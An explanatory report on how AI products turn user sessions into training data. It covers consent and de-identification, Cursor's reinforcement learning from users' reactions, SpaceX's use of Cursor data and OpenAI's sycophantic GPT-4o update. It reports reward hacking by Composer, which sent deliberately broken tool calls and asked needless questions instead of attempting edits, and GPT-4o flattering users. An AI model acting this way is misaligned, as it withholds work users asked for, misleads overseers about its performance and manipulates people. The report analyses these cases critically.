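# How AI products turn use into training data, and who steers what models get better at

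## How product use becomes training data

Companies that offer AI products record how people use them, and many train later models on part of what they record. Some records are small, such as a note that a programmer accepted one suggestion and deleted the next. Others are complete transcripts of a program reading files, running commands or sending messages on someone's behalf. A better model tends to attract more use, which yields more records to train on. The industry calls this loop the *data flywheel*.

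*Telemetry* means automatic records of what users do in a product, such as accepting, editing or deleting a suggestion. *Interaction data* is broader and covers prompts, outputs, the surrounding context and users' reactions. An AI *agent* is a system that works in steps and calls tools, such as a file reader or a command line. A *session log* is the full record of one agent session: instructions, files read, tools called, results and user replies. In a *user-approved session*, the user permitted the agent's actions, either one at a time or in advance, but permitting those actions does not mean agreeing to training. The *autonomous-action log* is the part of a session log that records steps the agent took without a person approving each one.

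The fullest public account of the process comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Makers of coding tools have published shorter accounts of much the same sequence.

### From the product to the dataset

The first step is recording what users do, and the product team decides in how much detail. GitLab, a platform for building software, counts the code suggestions that users accept and reject and measures how long each one stays on screen. GitHub records more kinds of data from its coding assistant, Copilot, including the code around the cursor, file names, the comments a programmer writes, how the programmer moves around a project, and which suggestions the programmer changed. A company can record use without training on it. GitLab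 logs full prompts, tool calls and results for customers who switch that on, but it trains no generative models.

The company then drops the records it has promised not to use, usually based on account type and consent setting. Business accounts are mostly exempt. The common rule for consumers is *opt-out*, meaning the company uses the data unless the user objects, rather than *opt-in*, which requires the user's agreement first. All six developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) trained on users' chats by default. The filter has gaps a user might not expect. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow the company to train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but not text that someone copies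 from there into the conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* page.

*De-identification* is the removal of names, account details and other identifiers from data before it is used. OpenAI released a model for this in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It marks eight kinds of text for masking, including people's names, addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords. In OpenAI's example, the model masks the sender, recipient, launch date and a file number in an e-mail about a product launch, but leaves in the plan for a second-quarter rollout. The model caught 98% of the identifying text on a standard benchmark, but OpenAI warns that it is not an anonymization tool. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay from January 2026, argues that coding transcripts also contain people's habits of decision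 and problem-solving, which cannot really be redacted and which a later model can learn to copy.

The remaining data is usually far too much to train on, so the company selects a sample. Nie and colleagues first discard near-duplicates. They then require that at least 10% of the sample come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter to the product, and that no single character supply more than 3%.

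Which sessions a model is trained on can determine whether the training helps. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used production logs from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to train the same model on different sets of 3,673 work segments. Each segment ran from a user's request to the agent's declaration that it had finished. The model solved 46.6% of 500 benchmark problems before this training, 46.2% after training on randomly chosen segments, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code survived intact in the project's final version. The last result is a modest gain of 19 problems for one model.

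### Four things a record can become

The simplest way to turn product use into training data is to make an example for the model to imitate. Each example pairs a context, such as a user's request, with a response, and training makes the model more likely to give that response. The example omits what the user did next, and its response is often not the one the user received. Meta generates several new replies to each logged conversation and keeps the one its scoring model rates highest, if that score clears a threshold. Zed, which makes a code editor, keeps the programmer's cursor position and recent edits but not what the programmer wrote next. A larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the continuation that Zed's small model is trained to reproduce.

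A record can also become a comparison: one context, two responses, and a mark against the better one. From many such pairs a *preference model* learns to give every response a score *r*, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The preference model can then score responses that no person has seen. A comparison records the context, both answers and their order, but not the reason for the preference. Someone other than the user can make the comparison. At Meta, paid, trained annotators rank alternative replies to users' logged conversations, so much of the judgment about which replies are better comes from the annotators.

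In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the *reward signal*, and training shifts the model toward outputs that score higher. A user's reaction can supply this signal directly. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes each agent action to a judge model together with whatever came next, such as a user's reply or an error message. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward, which reduces the reaction to one number. If a reply contains a usable correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the system also extracts it as a written hint and trains the model toward the answer it would have given if it had seen the hint. Such training is easier on *on-policy data*, which is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson,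 Trapani and colleagues) gives this as one reason the coding company Cursor keeps its loop from user reactions to a new model down to about five hours.

Finally, a session can become a task for other agents to attempt. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restore the project's code to a fixed earlier state, keep the user's first request, and record what the user later asked for and what prompted each request. A language model then plays the user. Most of what the original agent did is discarded, though its final code change can help the graders work out what a solution should do. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions became tasks, because the method needs recoverable code, a clear goal and an outcome that a grader can check locally. Wu and colleagues built the tasks to compare agents, but simulated environments for reinforcement learning also need a starting state, a goal and a check.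 *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has since built 89 tasks from recorded sessions, some of which start partway through, with the earlier turns supplied as history.

### Training, testing and release

Companies combine these materials. Meta first trains a model on examples to imitate, then uses preference pairs to make small fixes to safety and style, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise engagement. It then tests candidate models on conversations held back from training. Those that pass enter an *A/B test*, in which the company randomly splits users between two versions of a product and compares the results. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and checked the results after a week.

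Zed's procedure for its Zeta2 model was smaller and more cautious. Staff used the model first. Zed then ran it in the live product with its suggestions hidden, to catch faults. Next, it showed the suggestions to a few users and widened the release as long as the metrics, mainly the acceptance rate, stayed good. A release metric steers development even if it is never used in training, because a model that does badly on it does not ship. Once a model ships, its users start producing the next batch of records.

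### What reactions reveal

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up. *Implicit feedback* is a judgment the company infers from other evidence, such as a kept edit, a typed complaint or a passed test. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but scarce. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers. With those signals, a reward model's accuracy rose from 55% to 64%. The sample is small and webcam tracking is not typical of product use, but the experiment gives some idea of how much people reveal without pressing a button.

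Researchers disagree about how useful typed complaints are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using their content helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes much of the disappointment with such feedback to bad grading. The researchers asked two models to revise poor answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But when only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

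This experiment tested revision rather than training. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic judgments of what had been fixed. They agreed well on a second set of answers, where the researchers had planted known errors, and the comments helped there too. So the complaints probably carry useful information, and a company that grades its training data with another model may discard some of it.

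Agent sessions are easier to learn from than chats. When someone leaves a chat, the company cannot tell whether the answer satisfied them or they gave up. But an agent's action always produces visible output, such as the contents of a file, an error, a test result or a reply. *ECHO* (2026) trains agents to predict what the command line will print, so even a failed session teaches the model what its commands do.

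People also object more openly when they have working software to judge. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns. Across the collection, 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved project. These developers are early adopters, and other users may complain or check less.

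Even detailed step-by-step signals may leave the final outcome unclear. Wang and colleagues could tell whether code survived in only 4% of segments in the OpenHands logs, and whether the project accepted the change in only 6%. Passing tests also do not show that a user is satisfied. A model trained only on benchmark runs to predict success did no better than chance at predicting which code real users would keep, while the best model trained with production logs did clearly better. This is perhaps the best published evidence for why a company that already has plenty of tests would still want its users' sessions.

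### One coding session, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a programmer on a personal plan, with training switched on, asks a coding agent to fix a sales report that leaves out the last day of every month. The agent reads two files, one that builds the report and one that handles dates. It proposes an edit that adds the missing day to the report. The programmer rejects this and types, "The date range is wrong, fix it there." The agent proposes a second edit, in the date file, and the programmer accepts it. The agent runs the project's tests, and they pass.

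The session log holds all of this, including the text of both files. A log from a business account would normally be excluded at this point, but this one passes the filter. De-identification masks a colleague's name and a database password but leaves the code unchanged. The selection rule favours sessions whose code is kept, and the second edit is still in place a week later. The session can then yield the following records.

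| Step | Training records it can yield |
|---|---|
| Request | The prompt for an example to imitate; the opening instruction of a task |
| Two files read | An example of where to look, given such a request; context for every later record |
| First edit rejected | A negative reward; the losing side of a comparison; a hint, from the programmer's reply |
| Second edit accepted | An example to imitate; a positive reward; the winning side of the comparison |
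| Tests passed | A reward for the session as a whole; the check that decides whether another agent has solved the task |

The second edit came after the programmer's correction, so comparing it with the first doesn't show only what the model did. If the company treats both edits as responses to the original request, it trains the model to produce without help an edit that it actually produced with help. That may be what the company wants, but the training data no longer matches what happened. The acceptance is also uncertain evidence that the edit was good, since programmers in a hurry sometimes accept edits without reading them. The data also depends on what the interface records. If the product had logged acceptances but not rejections, the first edit would have produced no negative reward, and the session would have looked like a smooth success.

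### Training data from other sources

Companies can also get training data from sources other than their customers' sessions. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists crowd workers and licensed datasets among the company's sources. GitHub reports that training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, and cites that result as a reason to train on customers' use too. Developers can also simulate the work. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, learned partly from invented tools and tasks, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), an agent practises on virtual iPhones while a second model answers its questions in place of the phone's owner. *CUA-Master* (2026) even applies the term "data flywheel" to a loop of machine-made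 tasks that involves no users.

Simulation works well where a program can check the result. It is worse at reproducing the person giving the instructions, which Jackson and colleagues call the greatest difficulty in simulating Cursor's working conditions. Zed had a similar problem when it used a model to reconstruct editing histories from finished code. The histories were too tidy, without the typos and changes of mind of real programming, so the company switched to traces from open-source projects whose developers had opted in.

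People at an AI company decide which clicks to log, which sessions to keep and which user reactions count as rewards in training. Who makes these choices, and how far do the choices determine what models get better at? What rules could bind the people who make them, such as a duty to disclose, a requirement of consent, or limits on training on agents' logs?

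## Cursor: a coding model trained on its users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its creator, Anysphere, is a San Francisco startup that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought in August 2026. Anysphere has trained two systems on what Cursor's users do. Tab predicts the code a programmer is about to write and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Composer is an agent that edits code. The company converts users' reactions to both into a reward signal, and small choices in that conversion have changed how the models behave, sometimes in ways the company did not intend.

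### Tab: whether to suggest anything

Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so Tab has to decide whether to suggest anything as well as what to suggest. Cursor used a *policy-gradient* method, a kind of reinforcement learning that can train one model to make both decisions. A company could instead use a separate filter to hide weak suggestions.

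Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s. For Tab, the situation is the code around the cursor, and the action is either one particular suggestion or no suggestion. R(s, a) is the reward that follows. Training tries to raise the average reward, J(θ), and this formula gives the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ].

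The last term is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the reward and averages the result over many cases. An accepted suggestion therefore becomes more likely in similar situations and a rejected one less likely, without anyone having to write out the right suggestion. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, making a rejected suggestion less likely makes the alternatives more likely, including showing nothing.

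The size of the rewards determines how sure the model should be before it interrupts. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, which is worse than showing nothing. In general, if the reward for acceptance is A and the penalty for rejection is B, the threshold is B/(A + B). Equal values would put it at 50%, and swapping the two values in the example would put it at 75%. Whoever picks these numbers decides how often the product shows suggestions, even though no one writes a rule about it.

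Cursor reports that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 1,000 it made, they accepted 250 and rejected 750. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which programmers would accept 253 and reject 537. The gain is therefore almost entirely in fewer interruptions. That is worth having, but a rising acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a model writes better code or just makes fewer suggestions.

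### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor moved the method from Tab to its agent in March 2026. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, where the computer is easy to reproduce because the same command run on the same files generally prints the same output.

The user is harder to simulate. Programmers have aims they leave out of their requests, change course halfway, and may discover a preference only when they see it violated. A model that plays the user introduces its own errors, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and the agent then learns to satisfy the simulated user. Training on live sessions avoids this problem because the users are real.

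Each cycle starts when Cursor releases a version of Composer to users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The editor records what people do with the agent's work. Most exchanges are short enough that users react within an hour of the edit. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from sessions with that version and turns them into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become clearly worse. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four versions in a day.

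The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, which matters because the policy-gradient formula averages over actions that the current model takes. Records from an older version contain mistakes that the new version no longer makes and lack the ones it has just started making. A developer can correct for this by weighting each record by how much more often the new version would act that way, but the weights multiply across the many steps of an agent session. If the new version is 10% more likely to take each of 50 recorded steps, that session counts about 117 times, and a few such sessions can outweigh the rest. Jackson and colleagues find the signal noisy even with fresh data, and need large batches to see progress. They add that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

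This gives a large product an advantage beyond having more data. A company with a hundredth of the traffic would take weeks to gather what Cursor gathers in hours. It would have to either leave its model unchanged during that time or train on records from older versions of the model.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no group sizes, margins of error or starting levels. If one session in ten had previously drawn a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about three fewer such sessions in every thousand. The improvements are small but plausible, and a company that releases several times a day may be able to accumulate them.

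With this method, what Composer learns also depends on who uses it. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work, and they think live training suits this because the rewards come from the sessions of the people each version is for. Even without deliberate tailoring, most of the rewards will come from the kinds of work that Cursor's users often give Composer, and very few from work they do elsewhere.

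### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's training produced two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both resemble Tab's option of showing nothing, except that Cursor had not intended either one.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to send a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call removes the example from training without a penalty. Discarding these examples didn't directly reward broken calls, but it meant that nothing pushed the model away from them, while every honest failure that stayed in the data pushed it away from honest attempts at hard tasks. Composer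 learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a reply that asked a question and changed no code could not lose points for bad code. Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Some of this is desirable, since Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. With Tab, showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing once the suggestion is likely enough to succeed. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in Composer's reward function meant that its incentive to avoid edits never reversed in this way, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a fix. Cursor changed the reward function until the rate stabilized. The company has not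 disclosed the new formula, so outsiders cannot tell how it balances a needless question against a bad edit.

Jackson and colleagues draw a fairly optimistic lesson from this. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Live users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempt at cheating becomes, in effect, a bug report. The researchers argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

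The two episodes support only part of that argument. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but that reaction could not affect training because Cursor had discarded the example. Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which its staff had chosen to track separately from the reward and could also have tracked in a simulation. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it failed to do so.

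The published A/B measures might not have revealed the problem either. A model that avoids risky edits will make mostly safe ones, which tend to stay in the code. If Cursor calculates persistence as a share of the edits made, that figure would improve even as the agent did less of the work. Response times could improve too, since asking a question is probably quicker than writing the code.

Still, unlike a simulation, live use involves people with their own purposes, who complain, undo the work or leave. Their reactions are useful evidence if someone at the company looks for them outside the reward. Collecting this evidence also burdens users, who receive the broken calls and unnecessary questions until the next version arrives.

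Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours, and users to judge the finished result rather than a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer. It would be harder for an agent to avoid a bad score by stalling, but Cursor would have fewer judgments to learn from and wait longer for each.

### A comparison from Tencent

Cursor's results are self-reported. In May 2026, Hande Dong and colleagues published a more detailed study of a similar system, based on CodeBuddy, the coding assistant of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their method, *Echo*, is unrelated to the similarly named method for predicting command-line output.

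Echo learns from the code the programmer eventually wrote. When CodeBuddy receives a request for a suggestion, it has the code before and after the cursor. Echo uses these two blocks as anchors and tracks the code written between them, whether the programmer accepts a suggestion, edits it or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the anchors, Echo treats the code now between them as the correct answer to the original request. This is often far more code than one suggestion should contain, so a larger language model cuts it down to the next logical unit. A further step removes samples with faulty code, passwords or personal details.

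The model then trains to reproduce the result. If c₁, …, c_T are the tokens of the trimmed code, training minimizes

L = −Σ log P_θ(c_t | code before, code after, c₁, …, c_{t−1}).

This is imitation, whereas Tab uses reinforcement learning. A reward indicates that a suggestion was wrong, while the programmer's own code also shows what would have been right. But imitation makes the user's work itself the training target, whereas Tab's reward needs only a record of the user's reaction to code the model wrote.

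Here too, the model had to learn when to suggest nothing, so Dong and colleagues included empty examples in its training data. With 50,000 samples, the best mix was one empty example for every ten with code. Adding more empty examples made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. In real use there is often nothing to suggest, so the team departed from what users actually did to get the behaviour it wanted.

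The platform had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who made an average of 273 requests each per day, or about 2.7 million in total. That is less than 1% of Tab's volume. Dong and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 50,000 samples. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the model's share of users' code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate rose from 25.01% with the earlier model to 37.55% with the Echo model, and the share of code rose from 36.05% to 40.58%. The improvement appeared in every major programming language.

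The gain among outside users is more persuasive because it suggests that the model learned more than the habits of Tencent's own engineers. The five-month rise is harder to interpret because it is a trend rather than a randomized comparison, and the team kept changing how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data throughout. In a separate Python test, performance kept improving, though unevenly, as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 samples, but the test measured similarity to reference code rather than use by programmers.

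Tab's figures are a reason to doubt Dong and colleagues' claim that their production measures are "un-gamifiable". In relative terms, the acceptance rate inside Tencent rose by 39%, but the model's share of the code rose by only 9%. If suggestions stayed the same length and programmers produced as much code as before, the model must have been making about 22% fewer suggestions, close to the drop that Cursor reported for Tab. Because the model's share of the code grew, making fewer suggestions can't explain all of the improvement. But it probably explains some of the rise in the acceptance rate, as it did at Cursor.

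The study supports Cursor's basic claim that ordinary use contains enough information to improve a coding model noticeably, even at a modest scale. It also identifies a weakness that Composer's measure of persistent edits shares. Code that stays in a project may be a quick workaround that the programmer meant to replace, and a model trained on it will learn the workaround. Dong and colleagues call this kind of usage data a "strategic moat" because it records private working knowledge that never appears on the public internet, so competitors cannot collect it.

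### Why SpaceX bought the company

Cursor had the users but not the largest models or computers. It built Composer 2 on a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company continued the base model's general training and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The report's main lesson is to scale up training while keeping it close to the work the model will do. Much of Cursor's own contribution was therefore its knowledge of that work, and a product with many professional users is a good source of such knowledge.

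SpaceX was in nearly the opposite position. It had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, and owned a huge stock of chips, but it trailed in coding. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, and that Cursor looked forward to using xAI's data centre complex in Memphis. In June SpaceX chose to buy, paying $60 billion in its own stock, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, which also cites xAI's need for talent after it lost dozens of engineers and data training staff.

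SpaceX explicitly gave data as a reason for the deal, writing in a regulatory filing that Cursor's close integration with programmers' daily work "generates valuable developer interaction data". IBTimes Australia's *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup*, which quotes the passage, lists improving Grok directly among the motives. SpaceX also presented the deal as a way to bring computing, models and applications under one owner. A data flywheel needs all three, and Cursor had until then borrowed or rented much of its computing and models.

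Cursor's data reached Grok before the purchase was complete. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceX's AI unit, states in a footnote that the model received extra training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its work as an agent. The card is dated 12 August, and the sale closed on 14 August.

It is hard to tell whether Cursor's data made much difference. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench, ahead of every other model tested, but did not come first on any of the other five coding benchmarks in the card. We would expect this if the data had made the model good at Cursor's kind of work. But its improvement over its predecessor, Grok 4.5, suggests otherwise. At the same effort setting, its score rose by 3.2 points on CursorBench, compared with 10.3 on a command-line benchmark and 11.9 on DeepSWE, another software benchmark. SpaceXAI changed several parts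 of the training at once and published no version trained without the Cursor data.

### What users had agreed to

Cursor does not train on data from users who choose Privacy Mode. If Privacy Mode is off, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions "to improve our AI features and train our models", according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

The important word there is "our". When Cursor was independent, a reader would naturally have taken "our models" to mean Tab and Composer. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, an archived copy of the terms, shows the same wording in September 2026. By then SpaceX owned Cursor, which went on to train the next model, Grok 4.7, jointly with SpaceXAI. The same permission therefore likely covers more models than it did before the purchase.

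The question is more serious for Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI collected the model's training data no later than June 2026, when Cursor was still a separate company. In an undated listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service, Cursor promised that with Privacy Mode off it might store some data to improve its product, but "never for third-party training". SpaceXAI looks very much like a third party at that date. Cursor could reply that it helped to develop Grok 4.6, which would make Grok one of its own models, or that the promise doesn't cover anonymized data. Either reply might succeed legally, but a programmer who had read the listing would have had little reason to expect this use.

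The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's own engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing. The investigation doesn't prove that confidential data reached SpaceX, but it does suggest that even people working on the product were unsure of the boundary between the two companies' data.

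Users could have learned some of this from published documents, but with difficulty. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such changes, Cursor edited its data-use page on 15 July to add SpaceXAI to the companies whose data policies users should consult. Cursor also removed the names of three firms that run its models, and a sentence stating that prompts might go to the provider of whichever model the user selected. It removed a footnote as well, which had exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025 from this sharing. ConductAtlas rated the edit as low in severity, and the exemption no longer mattered if Cursor had stopped the sharing. If it had not, people with older accounts lost a written promise. Even ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the September version still described the exemption as applying.

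SpaceX's disclosure was also uneven. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, mentions Cursor workflow data in its general description of the training material. But its section on user data, where a worried user would probably look first, describes only interactions with Grok. In its post announcing the completed sale, Cursor (2026) promised stronger and cheaper models but did not mention user data. Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) that days later Cursor turned on Origin, a code-hosting service, by default for paying users without publishing data terms for it.

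Users let Cursor learn from their sessions in return for a better code editor, and arguably they got what they agreed to, since Grok 4.6 was available in Cursor on every plan. But their sessions also helped improve a general office assistant from a different company, because SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 the default model in its add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. SpaceXAI also sold access to the model through its own developer platform.

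Users also cannot easily take the permission back. Turning on Privacy Mode keeps later sessions out of training, but it does not remove the effect of earlier ones from a finished model. The older records may also still exist, as a security breach in the autumn showed. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. The attacker used the key to copy session logs, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to train on. A small number of the logs still contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's internal tools and eventually placed a malicious program in its extension marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have received it.

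The logs belonged to fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off, and Cursor informed each of them. But sessions recorded under one owner were still in shared storage after another had taken over, and de-identification had missed passwords and keys. Fireworks was one of the three firms whose names Cursor had removed from its data-use page in July.

When Cursor changed owners, OpenAI, which supplied it with models, was in a much stronger position than Cursor's users. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, its contract gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control. On 28 August it gave notice that it would cut off access on 12 November, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It later extended the deadline, and in December it reached a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed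 Cursor Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and strengthens the limits on how SpaceX may use their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). Cursor's data-use page gives users no comparable right, when the company changes hands, to reconsider or to withdraw sessions they have already provided.

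## ChatGPT and Meta's chatbots: training on approval and engagement

A chat, unlike a coding session, seldom shows whether the answer helped. Companies that train chat models on how people use them therefore tend to measure approval (such as a thumbs-up or a heart) or engagement (how often people come back and how much they do each time). OpenAI and Meta have both described what their models learned from these measures. People liked the models more, but the models also picked up habits neither company wanted.

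### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy* is the usual term for a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

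OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals. Some concern correctness, helpfulness and safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

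A simplified calculation shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Let the total reward for an answer be

R = w_m · r_m + w_u · r_u,

where r_m is the score from the main signal, r_u is the score from user ratings, and the two w's are their weights. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. The main signal still has the larger weight, but training now pushes the model towards flattery, and it does so again in every similar conversation.

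It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings. The ratings probably strengthened a tendency the model already had, since there were signs of trouble before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling e-mails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

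### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, so they were poorly suited to a case where the user was the person at risk. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off, though they meant its tone more than flattery.

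The new version did better in the A/B test. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This was a weak check on a model that the company had just trained to earn better ratings, because if the model had learned to earn them by flattery, the flattery would have counted as an improvement.

OpenAI then put its favourable metrics ahead of its testers' unease. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. So at least some people inside OpenAI had seen part of the problem in time.

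### What OpenAI has changed and reported since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results are good. This is probably the most important change because it lets people overrule the A/B results. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. In its first statement on the episode, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

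OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. It collected conversations resembling real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed test where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

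The fixed test is weaker evidence than the A/B figures, since a score should fall when a company trains a model to lower it. The A/B figures come from real conversations, but they are preliminary, and OpenAI gave only the relative change. The figures also imply that the GPT-4o still in use that summer, months after the rollback, was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement on OpenAI's own scale.

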